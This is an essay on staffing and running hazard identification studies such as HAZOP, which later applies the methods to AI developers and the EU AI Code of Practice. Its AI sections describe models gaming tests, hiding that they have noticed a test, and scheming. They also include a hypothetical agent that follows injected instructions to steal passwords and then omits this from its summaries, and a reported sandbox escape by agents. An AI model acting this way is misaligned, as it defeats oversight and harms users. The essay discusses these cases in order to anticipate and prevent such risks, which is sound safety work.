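In the early 1990s, Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies for the Health and Safety Executive and interviewed contacts at seven of them. A large majority had changed the Chemical Industries Association's guidelines, the classic description of HAZOP, in ways unique to the company. Companies that used contract leaders generally vetted them, but only a few assessed leaders or had an observer sit in on meetings, and some had no way of testing their procedure. Some recorded only the rows that needed action, whereas others made an entry for every guide word. Two companies that have both carried out a HAZOP may therefore have done quite different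 things. The researchers chose the companies for variety and warn against statistical analysis of so few answers. They did not count missed hazards.

*Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) comes closer to measuring what teams miss. It measures how successfully real HAZOPs in the oil and gas industry and a "cold eyes" structured what-if review each identified hazards. But the cold eyes review differed from the HAZOPs in both technique and the reviewers' familiarity with the plant, so the comparison cannot isolate the leader's contribution.

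Voting before discussion is one way to stop a team from agreeing too early. In *The Influence of Cognitive and Motivational Biases While Establishing Consensus* (2019), over 100 participants in studies at several companies voted on the severity and likelihood of each scenario, discussed it, and voted again. The researchers looked for differences by role and years of experience in how severe people judged the consequences to be compared with the group, and in how reluctant they were to change their votes, which the researchers called "stubbornness". Both measures use the group's consensus as the reference point, and the consensus can be wrong. A corrosion engineer who rightly refused to give way to six process engineers would count as stubborn. The participants also voted only on scenarios the team had already found, so the study can't show whether voting helps a team find more. The first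 votes are still worth keeping in the minutes because they show who disagreed before the discussion.

*Rethinking HAZOP Leadership* reports Morrison's survey of 35 practitioners, conducted for a master's dissertation that Risktec has summarised. Of the respondents, 66% considered a leader's interpersonal skills as important as technical competence, 26% considered them more important, and 96% wanted leaders' training to include them. The sample is small, and Morrison calls the findings indicative. The survey collected opinions about what makes a study successful and did not measure how many hazards were found.

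No controlled experiment seems to have isolated the facilitator's effect on the hazards a team finds. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared three techniques, but each team selected its own moderator. In *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes* (1995), Anson, Bostrom and Wynne had 48 groups design a production strategy with a human facilitator, meeting software, both or neither. Finding hazards is a different task, so the result would not carry over directly, but the experimental design would. Researchers could randomly assign trained and untrained facilitators to similar teams, and have each team study a system whose hazards the researchers already know.

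Experiments on brainstorming bear on whether members should write down their ideas before anyone speaks. Groups that brainstorm aloud usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Toward the Solution of a Riddle* attributes most of this loss to production blocking, meaning that people have to wait while someone else talks. Its experiments cast doubt on fear of criticism as a major explanation. If hazard studies are similar, a friendly atmosphere will not be enough, and the leader should have everyone write down possible causes before the discussion. Doing this for every deviation would take too long, but it should be feasible for the difficult ones.

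A safety case can cite a facilitator's training and track record as reasons to think that the study avoided some well-known failures. But until someone tests facilitators properly, it cannot credibly claim that a certified facilitator increased coverage, the share of existing hazards that the team found, by any particular amount. Good minutes generally deserve more weight than the facilitator's certificate because they contain at least some evidence of what happened in the sessions.

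### Choosing a facilitator at an AI company

An AI company has to decide whether its facilitator should know machine learning deeply or mainly know the hazard identification method. Experienced HAZOP leaders disagree about the same question for chemical plants. Feltoe thinks leaders should be experts in HAZOP and need only enough engineering knowledge to understand and drive the review. Lihou argues that a leader who knows nothing about the plant gets little respect, and that members who understand it better will take over as soon as trouble arises.

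The best argument for a facilitator with deep knowledge of AI is that it helps in preparing the sessions. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts HAZOP to systems that include machine learning, and the analysis still begins with forming an expert team and identifying the system's elements. No engineering drawing shows all the elements of a language model. One element is the reward signal, the score that developers use in training to make some behaviour more likely. Applying the guide word "as well as" to it prompts the team to ask whether the scoring also rewards answers that merely look correct. A facilitator who has never heard of a reward signal will not put it on the list of elements. They may also struggle to challenge an engineer who says that a filter would catch any dangerous output.

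A facilitator who is a machine-learning expert, however, is more likely to share the engineers' assumptions and to answer questions that the team should be discussing. The people who know a particular model best have usually helped to build it, so the company may have to choose between a facilitator who knows the model well and one who is independent of its design. For a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Niknafs ran two controlled experiments on teams generating software requirements and found some, though not conclusive, support for the idea that teams do better when they mix analysts who know the subject with analysts who do not. This is a reason to include an outsider in the sessions, but it does not show that the outsider should lead them.

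The company should probably choose an experienced facilitator who knows enough about machine learning to explain how developers train, test and deploy a model, and to notice when an answer lacks evidence. Deeper knowledge of the field matters most before the sessions, when a machine-learning engineer from another project can help divide the system and choose the prompts. The facilitator should not be the line manager of any participant, since engineers may have to talk about mistakes in their own training runs.

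Lihou also makes private notes of potential problems while preparing, so that he can raise any that the team overlooks. An AI company could copy this by having the facilitator and the engineer each file such a list before the first session. It would then have a record of any listed problems that the team failed to raise, which most studies lack.

The company can test candidates on a past incident in about half a day. Suppose that its coding agent once deleted a customer's files after an engineer widened the agent's permissions, and that the company has since established why. The test could run as follows:

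1. The candidate, who does not know about the incident, receives a description of the system as it was the day before. He or she has two hours to divide it into parts and choose the prompts.
2. The candidate leads a 90-minute session with four employees who do not know about the incident either. One has instructions to dominate the discussion. Another has a relevant fact about the permissions and will mention it only if asked.
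3. Two observers, at least one of them an experienced facilitator, note whether the prompts covered permissions, whether the quiet member's fact came out, and whether the candidate supplied the causes instead of the team.
4. Someone who was not in the room reads the minutes and tries to work out why the team dismissed each deviation that it dismissed.
5. The candidate lists what the team did not know and whom it should have asked. Risktec considers this awareness the most important part of a leader's competence.

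The observers can mark each item as met or not yet met, as Braben recommends. They should give less weight to whether the team predicts the actual incident, because a good facilitator may have a weak team and a poor facilitator may be lucky. Each candidate needs a fresh group of employees with the same instructions, since anyone who has sat through one session will know what to look for in the next. Ninety minutes is also too short to judge stamina well, so an experienced leader should observe part of the successful candidate's first real study, preferably late in the week.

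## Composing the team and estimating what it missed

A facilitator can only draw out what the team members know. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *HAZOP*, ICI reviewed the hazard study techniques used across the company and concluded that their quality depended too heavily on who was in the team. It therefore asked its method study experts to devise a more formal procedure, which became HAZOP. Every HAZOP team now works from similar guide words, but different teams still produce different lists of hazards, and a few studies have measured the differences.

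### A small core with visiting specialists

IEC (2001), the first edition of the HAZOP guide, lists a study leader, a recorder, a designer, a user, specialists and, when required, a maintainer. A study always needs the designer's and the user's viewpoints, but the specialists can change with the stage of the project. If a contractor designed the system, the team should include people from both the contractor and the client.

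According to Primatech, the current edition replaces the old norm of four to seven members with the principle that the team should cover all relevant areas of knowledge, possibly by including suppliers and manufacturers. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering, however, recommends five to seven people, not counting the facilitator and the scribe.

Keeping a team small makes it hard to cover everything. A refinery study might need people who know about corrosion, instruments, reactive chemistry, fire protection and emergency planning, as well as the designer and the user. The usual compromise is a core team that attends throughout and specialists who come for particular sessions.

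Keeping the core team the same from day to day saves time and also helps members connect findings from different sessions. HAZOP examines the parts of a system one at a time, but IEC warns that a serious hazard may involve several parts interacting. If the team relies on a valve to protect a tank on Monday and learns on Thursday that the valve fails open, someone who attended both sessions may see the problem. A specialist who comes for one afternoon is unlikely to make that connection.

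The weak point of this arrangement is deciding when to call the specialist. Primatech's *PHA Team Member Roles That May Be Overlooked* suggests doing so when the team reaches a certain topic, when an issue arises, or when it examines a particular part of the process. Tying attendance to parts of the process is safest because the leader can plan it in advance. For example, if the materials engineer attends for every part that carries chemical A, the engineer will be there even if nobody else has thought of corrosion.

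Primatech also recommends including a devil's advocate and a senior engineer who has no experience of the process and can challenge what the others take for granted. It sees a case for having more than one person from the same discipline, since people do the same job in different ways. These suggestions are sensible, but Primatech offers no measurements to support them, and adopting them all would make the team large.

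### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

In the ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001), seven European teams separately analysed the risks of the same ammonia store. They came from research institutes, a consultancy, a university and the British safety regulator. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and facilities for unloading ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, could visit the site once, and shared the answers to one another's questions. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the scenarios the teams selected differed substantially in detail, but that all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events.

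The teams' agreement is encouraging only up to a point, because the researchers compared the lists with one another and had no independent list of the plant's hazards. An important event that all seven teams overlooked would not have shown up. Also, the teams were ranking accidents that could cause damage beyond the site boundary. At an ammonia store, these are mostly ruptures of tanks, pipes and loading arms, all of which appear on the drawings. Teams can easily agree that a pipe might burst without agreeing on the cause. Lauridsen and colleagues warn in a footnote that it would be misleading to apply the agreement to accident prevention, because the teams' techniques differ greatly in their ability to identify hazards and preventive measures.

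The teams then estimated how often each event would happen. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, five teams gave figures that ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or from once in 50 million years to once in 2,500. Much of this gap came from assumptions the teams had not agreed on. One team considered 10 metres of pipe and others 800 or 900. The team with the lowest figure assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year. When they all assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours, the range shrank to between 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, less than a factor of six.

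So the original spread is weak evidence about whether the teams saw different hazards, and their definitions are better evidence. For some teams, "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant that the entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid. One team took it to mean the loss of 40% of the roof. Anyone comparing the lists by their headings would have counted all of these as the same event.

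The arm that connects a truck to the plant posed a similar difficulty. One team divided its failure into four causes: mechanical rupture, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange and a faulty connection. General failure data existed only for mechanical rupture, so the team had to guess the rest. Even after the teams had agreed on common assumptions, its estimate was about 350 times the next highest. Lauridsen and colleagues call it exceptionally pessimistic. They may be right, but a team that thinks of more ways for something to fail will also tend to produce a higher estimate, and the comparison doesn't show whether the team was pessimistic or more thorough.

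### A group and a single analyst

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic safety, compared groups with a single analyst on three planned air traffic systems. The groups used a version of HAZOP adapted to human error. The analyst used TRACEr-lite, a method in which one person breaks a job into steps and checks each step against a classification of possible errors. *Individual and Group Approaches to Human Error Identification* (Shorrock, 2003) reports that the analyst identified about 91% of the air traffic controllers' errors that the groups identified, while the groups identified only about 42% of those the analyst identified.

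This comparison, which makes the groups look bad, was not like-for-like. The groups had time for only one or two tasks per system, while the analyst covered nine or ten. The groups also concentrated on errors with serious consequences and considered mistakes by pilots, which were outside the analyst's scope.

The annex, EUROCONTROL's *Individual and Group Approaches to Human Error Identification* (2003), lists the errors and other problems that the group and the analyst each identified for one task, putting arriving aircraft in order. Only ten of the 33 were on both lists. Another 12 were only on the group's list, such as confusion over a pilot's call sign and failure of the weather forecasting system, and 11 were only on the analyst's, such as a controller misreading the strip that carries a flight's details. The annex is inconsistent about how many of the group's 12 the analyst was supposed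 to look for, since its table gives one and its text gives 11. The table is probably right, because most of the 12 concern pilots or equipment.

Only two members of the project team attended that one-day group session, and no controller or pilot was available. A working controller might well have mentioned misread strips. Shorrock recommends that future groups always include a controller or pilot, a human factors specialist and a safety specialist. For one of the systems, Shorrock estimated that a full group study would take about 26.5 person-days and a full analysis by one person about 16, and suggests using a group early to find the critical tasks and an analyst later for the detail. The results fit that advice, but they can't show whether groups find more than individuals, because the method, the scope and the people all differed.

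### Checking the methods against accidents

Comparing two lists cannot reveal a hazard missing from both. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) instead checked four methods against accidents and disturbances. They collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a data bank. They then judged which of the contributing factors an analysis of the whole plant would have identified beforehand. The four methods were HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis, action error analysis (which looks for mistakes in the steps of a procedure) and the management oversight and risk tree (a structured search that includes failings of management).

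| Type of contributor | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 0.66 |
| Human | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
| All | 0.55 |

Nobody ran these analyses. Suokas and Pyy knew what had gone wrong in each case, and once you have read about a cause it is easy to believe that a team would have thought of it, which would make the figures too high. But incident reports probably contain more than their share of hazards that are difficult to find, because a hazard that an earlier study found and the plant then controlled is less likely to cause an incident. That would make the figures too low. The order of the categories seems more trustworthy than the numbers.

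The order also makes sense because HAZOP starts from a drawing, which doesn't show problems such as an overstretched maintenance department. ASSURANCE left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, so the agreement among its teams was about the kind of hazard that the methods handle best.

Suokas and Pyy found that maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were among the hardest contributors to identify. Yet the maintainer is the one role that IEC lists as needed only "when required". These results are a reason to follow Primatech's advice to include maintenance staff as well as operators, although Suokas and Pyy were assessing methods, not team composition.

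### Illustration: five analysts with one blind spot

An invented example gives a baseline for estimating how many more hazards a team misses when its members share a gap in knowledge. Suppose a system has 100 hazards and five analysts look for them separately, each finding 40. If their finds are independent, each analyst has a 0.6 chance of missing any given hazard, and the chance that all five miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Together they should find about 92 hazards.

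Now suppose that all five took the same degree, and that 20 of the hazards belong to a subject it left out. None of the analysts can find those 20. Each finds half of the other 80, which is still 40, so their individual totals are the same as before. The chance that all five miss any given one of those 80 is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so together they find about 78 hazards on average.

| Number of analysts | Found if there is no shared blind spot | Found if a fifth is invisible to all |
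|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 5 | 92% | 78% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% |

Adding similar analysts will never take the company past 80%. With two analysts, the columns differ by only four points, so a small trial would hardly reveal the problem.

Suppose instead that the company replaces the fifth analyst with a specialist in the missing subject, who finds 10 of the 20 invisible hazards and nothing else. The other four analysts find 75 between them, so the new team finds 85. The specialist alone would have found 10% of the hazards and each of the others 40%, so a company that chose people by their individual scores would have rejected the person who added most to the team's total.

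Real hazards also vary in how hard they are to find. Even without a complete blind spot, five people who each find 40% will usually find less than 92% together, because they will all find the easy ones.

### Illustration: what two lists suggest about a third

The overlap between two lists of hazards can be used to estimate how many hazards are on neither. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and later checking what share of a second catch is marked. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, apply this technique, called capture-recapture, to hazards.

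Suppose that a team in Leeds finds 40 hazards in a design, a team in Lyon finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Lyon found 20 of Leeds's 40, or half. If Lyon finds half of all the hazards, its 30 must be half the total, so there are 60. The formula is:

total ≈ (number on one list × number on the other) ÷ number on both = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different hazards, because the 20 shared ones count only once. The estimate is therefore that both teams missed ten.

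The calculation requires the teams to work independently and every hazard to be about equally easy to find. Both lists must also refer to the same system, and somebody has to match the entries correctly. The next table shows what happens when the teams are not independent. In every row, 60 hazards exist, Leeds finds 40 and Lyon finds 30, but the number found by both teams changes.

| Relation between the teams | On both lists | Found by at least one team | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Really missed |
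|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different specialisms | 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 | 2 |
| Independent | 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Same training | 28 | 42 | 43 | 1 | 18 |

The teams with the same training miss the most hazards but get the lowest estimates of how many they missed. They look in the same places, so their lists overlap heavily, and the formula gives a lower estimate when the overlap is larger. The teams with different specialisms miss almost nothing, but their lists overlap so little that the formula overestimates what remains by dozens of hazards. Overestimating wastes effort but is much less dangerous than underestimating.

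### Two contractors' hazard logs

Caseley and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to try this on a real project, because two contractors were competing to supply the Ministry of Defence with equipment for a mobile land platform. Both worked from the same user requirement and safety standard. One spent 344 hours and the other 350 on three tasks related to hazard identification. Halfway through this phase of the project, an independent safety auditor matched the entries in the two contractors' hazard logs. A different auditor did the same at the end, without seeing the earlier results.

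| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both logs | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The halfway figures leave out some optional enhancements that were dropped before the phase ended. By the final estimate, each contractor had found between 85% and 88% of the hazards, and only about one hazard was missing from both logs. Caseley and colleagues think the improvement may be due to the process maturing.

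That may be part of the explanation, but the number of different hazards on the two logs fell from 56 to 46, which could not have happened if the contractors had only found more. Either they merged or deleted entries, or the second auditor was more willing to treat two entries as the same hazard. Matching is partly subjective. For example, one contractor had grouped together a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications, where the other had only "human error".

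The final estimate is probably too low. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects, and two teams with similar checklists will record many of the same hazards. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that easily found hazards can bias the result. There was also some upward bias, because the designs differed and a few hazards may have existed in only one of them. Even so, this evidence is too weak to justify telling a buyer that only one hazard remained.

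The unmatched entries were arguably more useful than the estimate. Only one contractor had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation. Both are ordinary hazards that a competent team might be expected to find. The Ministry's project team told the winning contractor about some of its potential omissions, which it could hardly have done with only one log.

The two contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they had both found. In two cases, one considered the consequences negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of the disagreements had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials, but no one looked for it until the comparison prompted them to.

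### Choosing members and keeping their lists

A company should choose team members who each know something the others do not. Experience is a less reliable guide than it seems. Caseley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Suokas in which the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. People with different job titles may also know much the same things if they all learned about accidents from the same course or have spent their whole careers at one plant. It helps to ask candidates which failures they have dealt with personally, and to prefer those whose answers nobody else on the team could have given.

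The team will still have nobody to cover some subjects. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have yet to investigate. This is another reason to record any gaps in the team's competence.

Members should write their own lists before the first meeting, both because of the brainstorming experiments and because the lists are no longer independent once members have heard one another. Each person should receive the same description of the system, the same definition of a hazard and the same amount of time. Each entry should name the part of the system involved and how the harm would occur, because "catastrophic rupture of the tank" meant three different things to the teams in ASSURANCE.

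A company could collect lists of hazards from a dozen people and invite only half of them to the meetings. This would let it hear from a maintenance fitter, or from a specialist whose subject may turn out not to matter, without taking much of their time.

Somebody outside the team should then match the entries by a rule fixed in advance, and keep the original entries. If the person matching the Leeds and Lyon lists decided that four more pairs of entries described the same hazard, the overlap would rise from 20 to 24. The estimated total would then fall from 60 to 50, and the estimated number missed from ten to four. Because a few matching decisions can change the result this much, it is better to calculate the estimate with both strict and generous matching and report both results.

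Choosing people who know different things conflicts with using the overlap between their lists to estimate what they missed. A corrosion engineer and a control engineer should produce lists with little in common, so the formula would overestimate the number of missing hazards. The comparison works better between two people in the same field. If two corrosion engineers each list ten corrosion hazards and share only three, others probably remain, and the company should ask a third engineer. Sharing nine is reassuring only if the two trained and worked in different places, and even then the overlap can't be used to estimate missed hazards outside their field. Having two people in every field would be expensive, so a company might do it only in the fields where a missed hazard would be worst.

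When testing or an incident reveals a new hazard after the study, the company can check whether anyone had written it on their individual list. If nobody had, the team lacked the knowledge, and the company should look for a new member who has it. If somebody had but the hazard never reached the minutes, the problem was how the sessions ran, and recruiting another expert would not fix it.

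## The expertise that AI hazards call for

An AI company that wants a team with varied expertise has to decide which subjects to cover. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a useful starting point. This voluntary document describes how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must examine four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyber attacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. These risks correspond roughly to four fields of expertise, and different specialists within each field would notice different hazards.

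### Biology and chemistry

A machine-learning engineer can measure how many questions about pathogens a model answers correctly, but may not know how much those answers would help someone make a weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a reviewer with the right expertise would check whether such a test measures the ability to create a weapon or only general microbiology. The reviewer would also check that the laboratory questions cover the bottleneck capabilities, which are those that experts consider necessary for making a weapon. If they don't, even a very high or very low score may mean little.

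A virologist knows which laboratory procedures tend to fail and what experienced workers do about it that textbooks leave out, so they can judge whether a model's advice on a difficult procedure is good. A biosecurity analyst studies who might attempt an attack, what skills and materials they lack, and which controls stand in their way, and can say whether anyone likely to misuse the advice would get as far as that procedure. Neither is likely to know much about chemical weapons. The Forum mentions that people who test safeguards may need to know alternative notations for chemical compounds. A filter designed by someone who knows only the common names could miss these.

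The analyst is particularly useful when a company changes who can use the model. Developers sometimes run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that are withheld from the public. A virologist has no special training in how applicants might deceive the vetters. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations have focused on ordinary release and have covered trusted access programmes less consistently.

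The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' practice in general terms and gives no case in which a biologist changed a particular result. Its account of where such knowledge matters is therefore informed opinion, and it comes from the companies that hire these experts.

### Cybersecurity

A vulnerability researcher looks for flaws in software and works out how an attacker could exploit them. Developers often test models on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to ask whether these exercises test real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. It considers experienced attackers well placed to judge whether a model would help in a real attack.

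A network operator knows what happens after a break-in. Suppose a model finds a flaw that lets an outsider restart a hospital's appointment system. A researcher may rate it as minor because the outsider can't read or change records. But the operator may know that the system takes four hours to come back online and that the hospital can't install a fix before the weekend.

Both may concentrate on what the model can do to other people's systems and overlook weaknesses in the developer's own. At a workshop reported by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, one speaker pointed out that vulnerabilities can be anywhere in an AI system, including the ordinary software around the model. She estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen. This is one person's estimate, but it is a reason to include a software security engineer who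 has no particular interest in AI.

The Code requires evaluators to be at least as good at getting the model to perform as the attackers in the scenario they are testing. A company testing for misuse by professional criminals therefore can't rely on someone who has only run public benchmarks.

### The training and internals of models

Experts in the other fields depend on test results, but it takes a machine-learning specialist to know when those results are misleading. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, lists several ways this can happen. A model may look up the answers online, disable the checks on its work, or find a solution file left in the test environment. It may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test,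 and may not mention that it has noticed. The company that runs the model may also have set it up badly, so that it performs worse than it could. A virologist who sees a low biology score would have no reason to suspect any of these problems.

Different specialists would deal with different parts of the problem. A training engineer knows which behaviour the reward signal encouraged, including behaviour that nobody intended. An interpretability researcher studies how a model's internal activity produces its answers, and might find signs that the model recognised it was being tested. An evaluation specialist knows how to read the logs and would probably be the first to notice a bad test set-up.

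Recent work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that specialises in detecting scheming, illustrates what such knowledge contributes. A scheming model secretly pursues aims that its developers do not share. Feakins and colleagues report that the two organisations presented a training method as reducing the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. An ordinary test of knowledge or skill would not have measured this risk. Interpreting the improvement takes the same expertise, because a model that had become better at recognising tests could also score under 1%.

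This knowledge also helps experts in the other fields. The Frontier Model Forum notes that training a model to refuse requests often changes it only superficially, so the harmful capability remains accessible. An engineer who knows this would tell the biologists to test both the version the public will use and one with as few safeguards as possible.

### Social and psychological harm

A company can exclude this field by defining hazards too narrowly. Feakins and colleagues discuss an influential proposal for AI safety cases that counts a harm as catastrophic if it involves thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This definition leaves out psychological harm from sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. Under that definition, a psychologist could attend every session and still have no grounds for adding sycophancy to the list of hazards. Feakins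 and colleagues therefore ask who decides which hazards count. The Code is broader than its four compulsory risks, because developers must also draw on a list of examples that includes risks to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes.

A clinical psychologist would recognise that a model's friendly agreement could strengthen a delusion in someone who is already ill. A political scientist would be more likely to notice that individually harmless messages could influence an election when sent to millions of people. A child protection specialist would ask who actually uses the product, whatever minimum age the terms of service set.

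Such harms can be rare per conversation but frequent overall. If one conversation in 100,000 seriously harms a vulnerable user, and people have 20 million conversations with the model each day, there would be about 200 cases a day. But a test of 10,000 ordinary conversations would have a 90% chance of including no such case. A psychologist who knows what to look for can write test conversations in which the user is already vulnerable, and may find the harm with only a few dozen.

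People affected by AI may know about harms that no professional has studied. The Code lists surveys, community consultations and interviews with members of the public among the ways developers can gather information about a risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. Here too, the case for including affected people is based on what tests tend to leave out, not on a count of the extra hazards they found.

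### Hazards between fields

Suppose a company is about to release an agent that fixes bugs in its customers' software and can install the fixes without a person approving each one. After the release, an attacker files a bug report containing hidden instructions to copy a customer's passwords, and the agent follows them. In training, the agent scored higher for tidy summaries, so its summary mentions only the bug it fixed. The customer's engineers read the summaries but not the full logs, and the theft continues for weeks.

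This hazard combines misuse by an attacker with misbehaviour by the model. A security specialist would probably foresee the hidden instructions, but might expect the agent's summary to reveal what happened. A training specialist might know that the summaries leave things out, but consider this a minor quality flaw. The customer's engineers know that nobody reads the logs, which seems harmless as long as the summaries are accurate. Each of them knows part of the hazard and has a sensible reason to give it a low priority.

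A real incident in July 2026 also involved several fields. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for tests, and spent days inside the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anticipating this would have required some knowledge of how agents behave when they pursue a goal, how a sandbox can fail, and what operators at a different company would notice. It is impossible to tell from the incident alone whether a team with a better mix of expertise would have anticipated it.

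A safeguard in one field can also create a hazard in another. Feakins and colleagues describe a case where a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to stop it from helping with weapons. The same training can make the model more sycophantic, and the person responsible for the risk may accept that. A biologist who reviewed the safeguard would see only the improvement. Feakins and colleagues also point out that safety and security have historically been separate disciplines, so each side may assume that the other has covered a hazard like the stolen passwords.

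Somebody therefore needs to be responsible for joining the parts. A systems safety engineer is trained to follow a hazard through people, software and equipment without being an expert in any of them. Mylius cites a pilot study in which two Google engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects and judged that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had been done at the start. This is encouraging, though they were judging with hindsight. In a discussion summarised by the National Academies, the researcher Weidinger also cited the success of system safety engineering in aerospace when she argued for evaluations that include human and social factors.

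The engineer can't do this alone. An operations specialist knows how people actually use the system, including which alarms they ignore and who is on duty overnight. People who represent those affected can identify harm to people who aren't the company's customers. In the example, those affected might be patients who have never heard of the agent but whose clinic had its password stolen.

The Code contains lists that a facilitator could use to look for such hazards. It names 14 capabilities that are possible sources of risk, such as finding ways to attack computers; 10 propensities, such as acting without regard for the law; and 13 other sources, such as access to tools. Taking one item from each list gives 1,820 combinations, far too many to discuss, but the systems engineer could pick about 30 that suit the product and raise each in a session with people from at least two fields.

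### What developers disclose about who identifies their hazards

In describing the 2025 safety frameworks, Mylius quotes the phrase "workshops and exercises with experts". This could mean that six virologists proposed hazards over a week, or that one spent an hour commenting on a list the company had already written. A reader also cannot tell whether anyone looked for hazards that fall between fields.

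Under the Code, a developer's framework must also describe how the company allocates responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management is adequate. In the Code's model arrangement, the executive responsible for risk assessments does not also run research or product development. The framework's required contents do not include the specialities or qualifications of the people who identified the risks. A company may also publish only a summary of its framework, with commercially sensitive information removed.

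In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers make judgements that affect how safe a model appears, such as when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. That is a fair description of what the public can see, but signatories of the Code must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules. The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office could therefore find out who drew up a hazard list, even where a reader of the published safety case could not.

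Developers could disclose much more without revealing anything dangerous. For each speciality, a company could publish how many people took part, how many were employees, how many sessions they attended and how many hazards they raised first. Feakins and colleagues think developers are already well placed to keep hazard logs, since they publish test results and system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company has tried to reduce them. Adding a column to the log for the speciality of whoever raised each hazard would take very little work.

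### What rules require of evaluators

The Code has more to say about the people who test models. An evaluation team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk, and the Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used
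- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience where the field is new

All of these qualifications would appear on a CV, and none requires people to have shown that they can find a hazard. Some are much better evidence of that ability than others. Someone who has designed a widely used test has at least done something close to the task, whereas a virologist with a doctorate may never have tested an AI model, so the rest of the team has to supply that experience. Sensibly, the Code also requires developers to give evaluators enough time, and suggests that at least 20 working days would suit most risks.

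These qualifications apply to people who evaluate risks that have already been identified. The Code requires a structured process for identifying risks but sets no qualifications for the people who do it. Even an excellent team of evaluators could therefore measure the wrong things. The Code reduces this danger somewhat by requiring evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

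Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, as well as skill and experience in evaluating models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which compared eight developers' external testing with the Code, notes that they must also follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. Evaluators with the necessary expertise may be hard to find, since the Frontier Model Forum says few people combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

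The AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports positive feedback along with questions and concerns. Participants' suggestions included changes to how the Office would score financial and management independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) had invited applicants partly on the basis of their experience in evaluating models, so the Office may later score some of them under the system they commented on, though they are also the people most likely to know whether it would work. The workshop did not cover the requirements for the AI Act's scientific panel or for experts the Commission may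 itself appoint to carry out evaluations.

The International Network's guidance sets no qualifications for evaluators, although it is written for outside organisations that evaluate models. It covers automated tests, in which a program, often another model, grades the answers. It leaves out assessments that require specialist knowledge, attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. A biologist or a security specialist would be most useful in those evaluations. Even for automated tests, the guidance calls for subject expertise when evaluators have to show that a benchmark relates to the danger they care about. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's further guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

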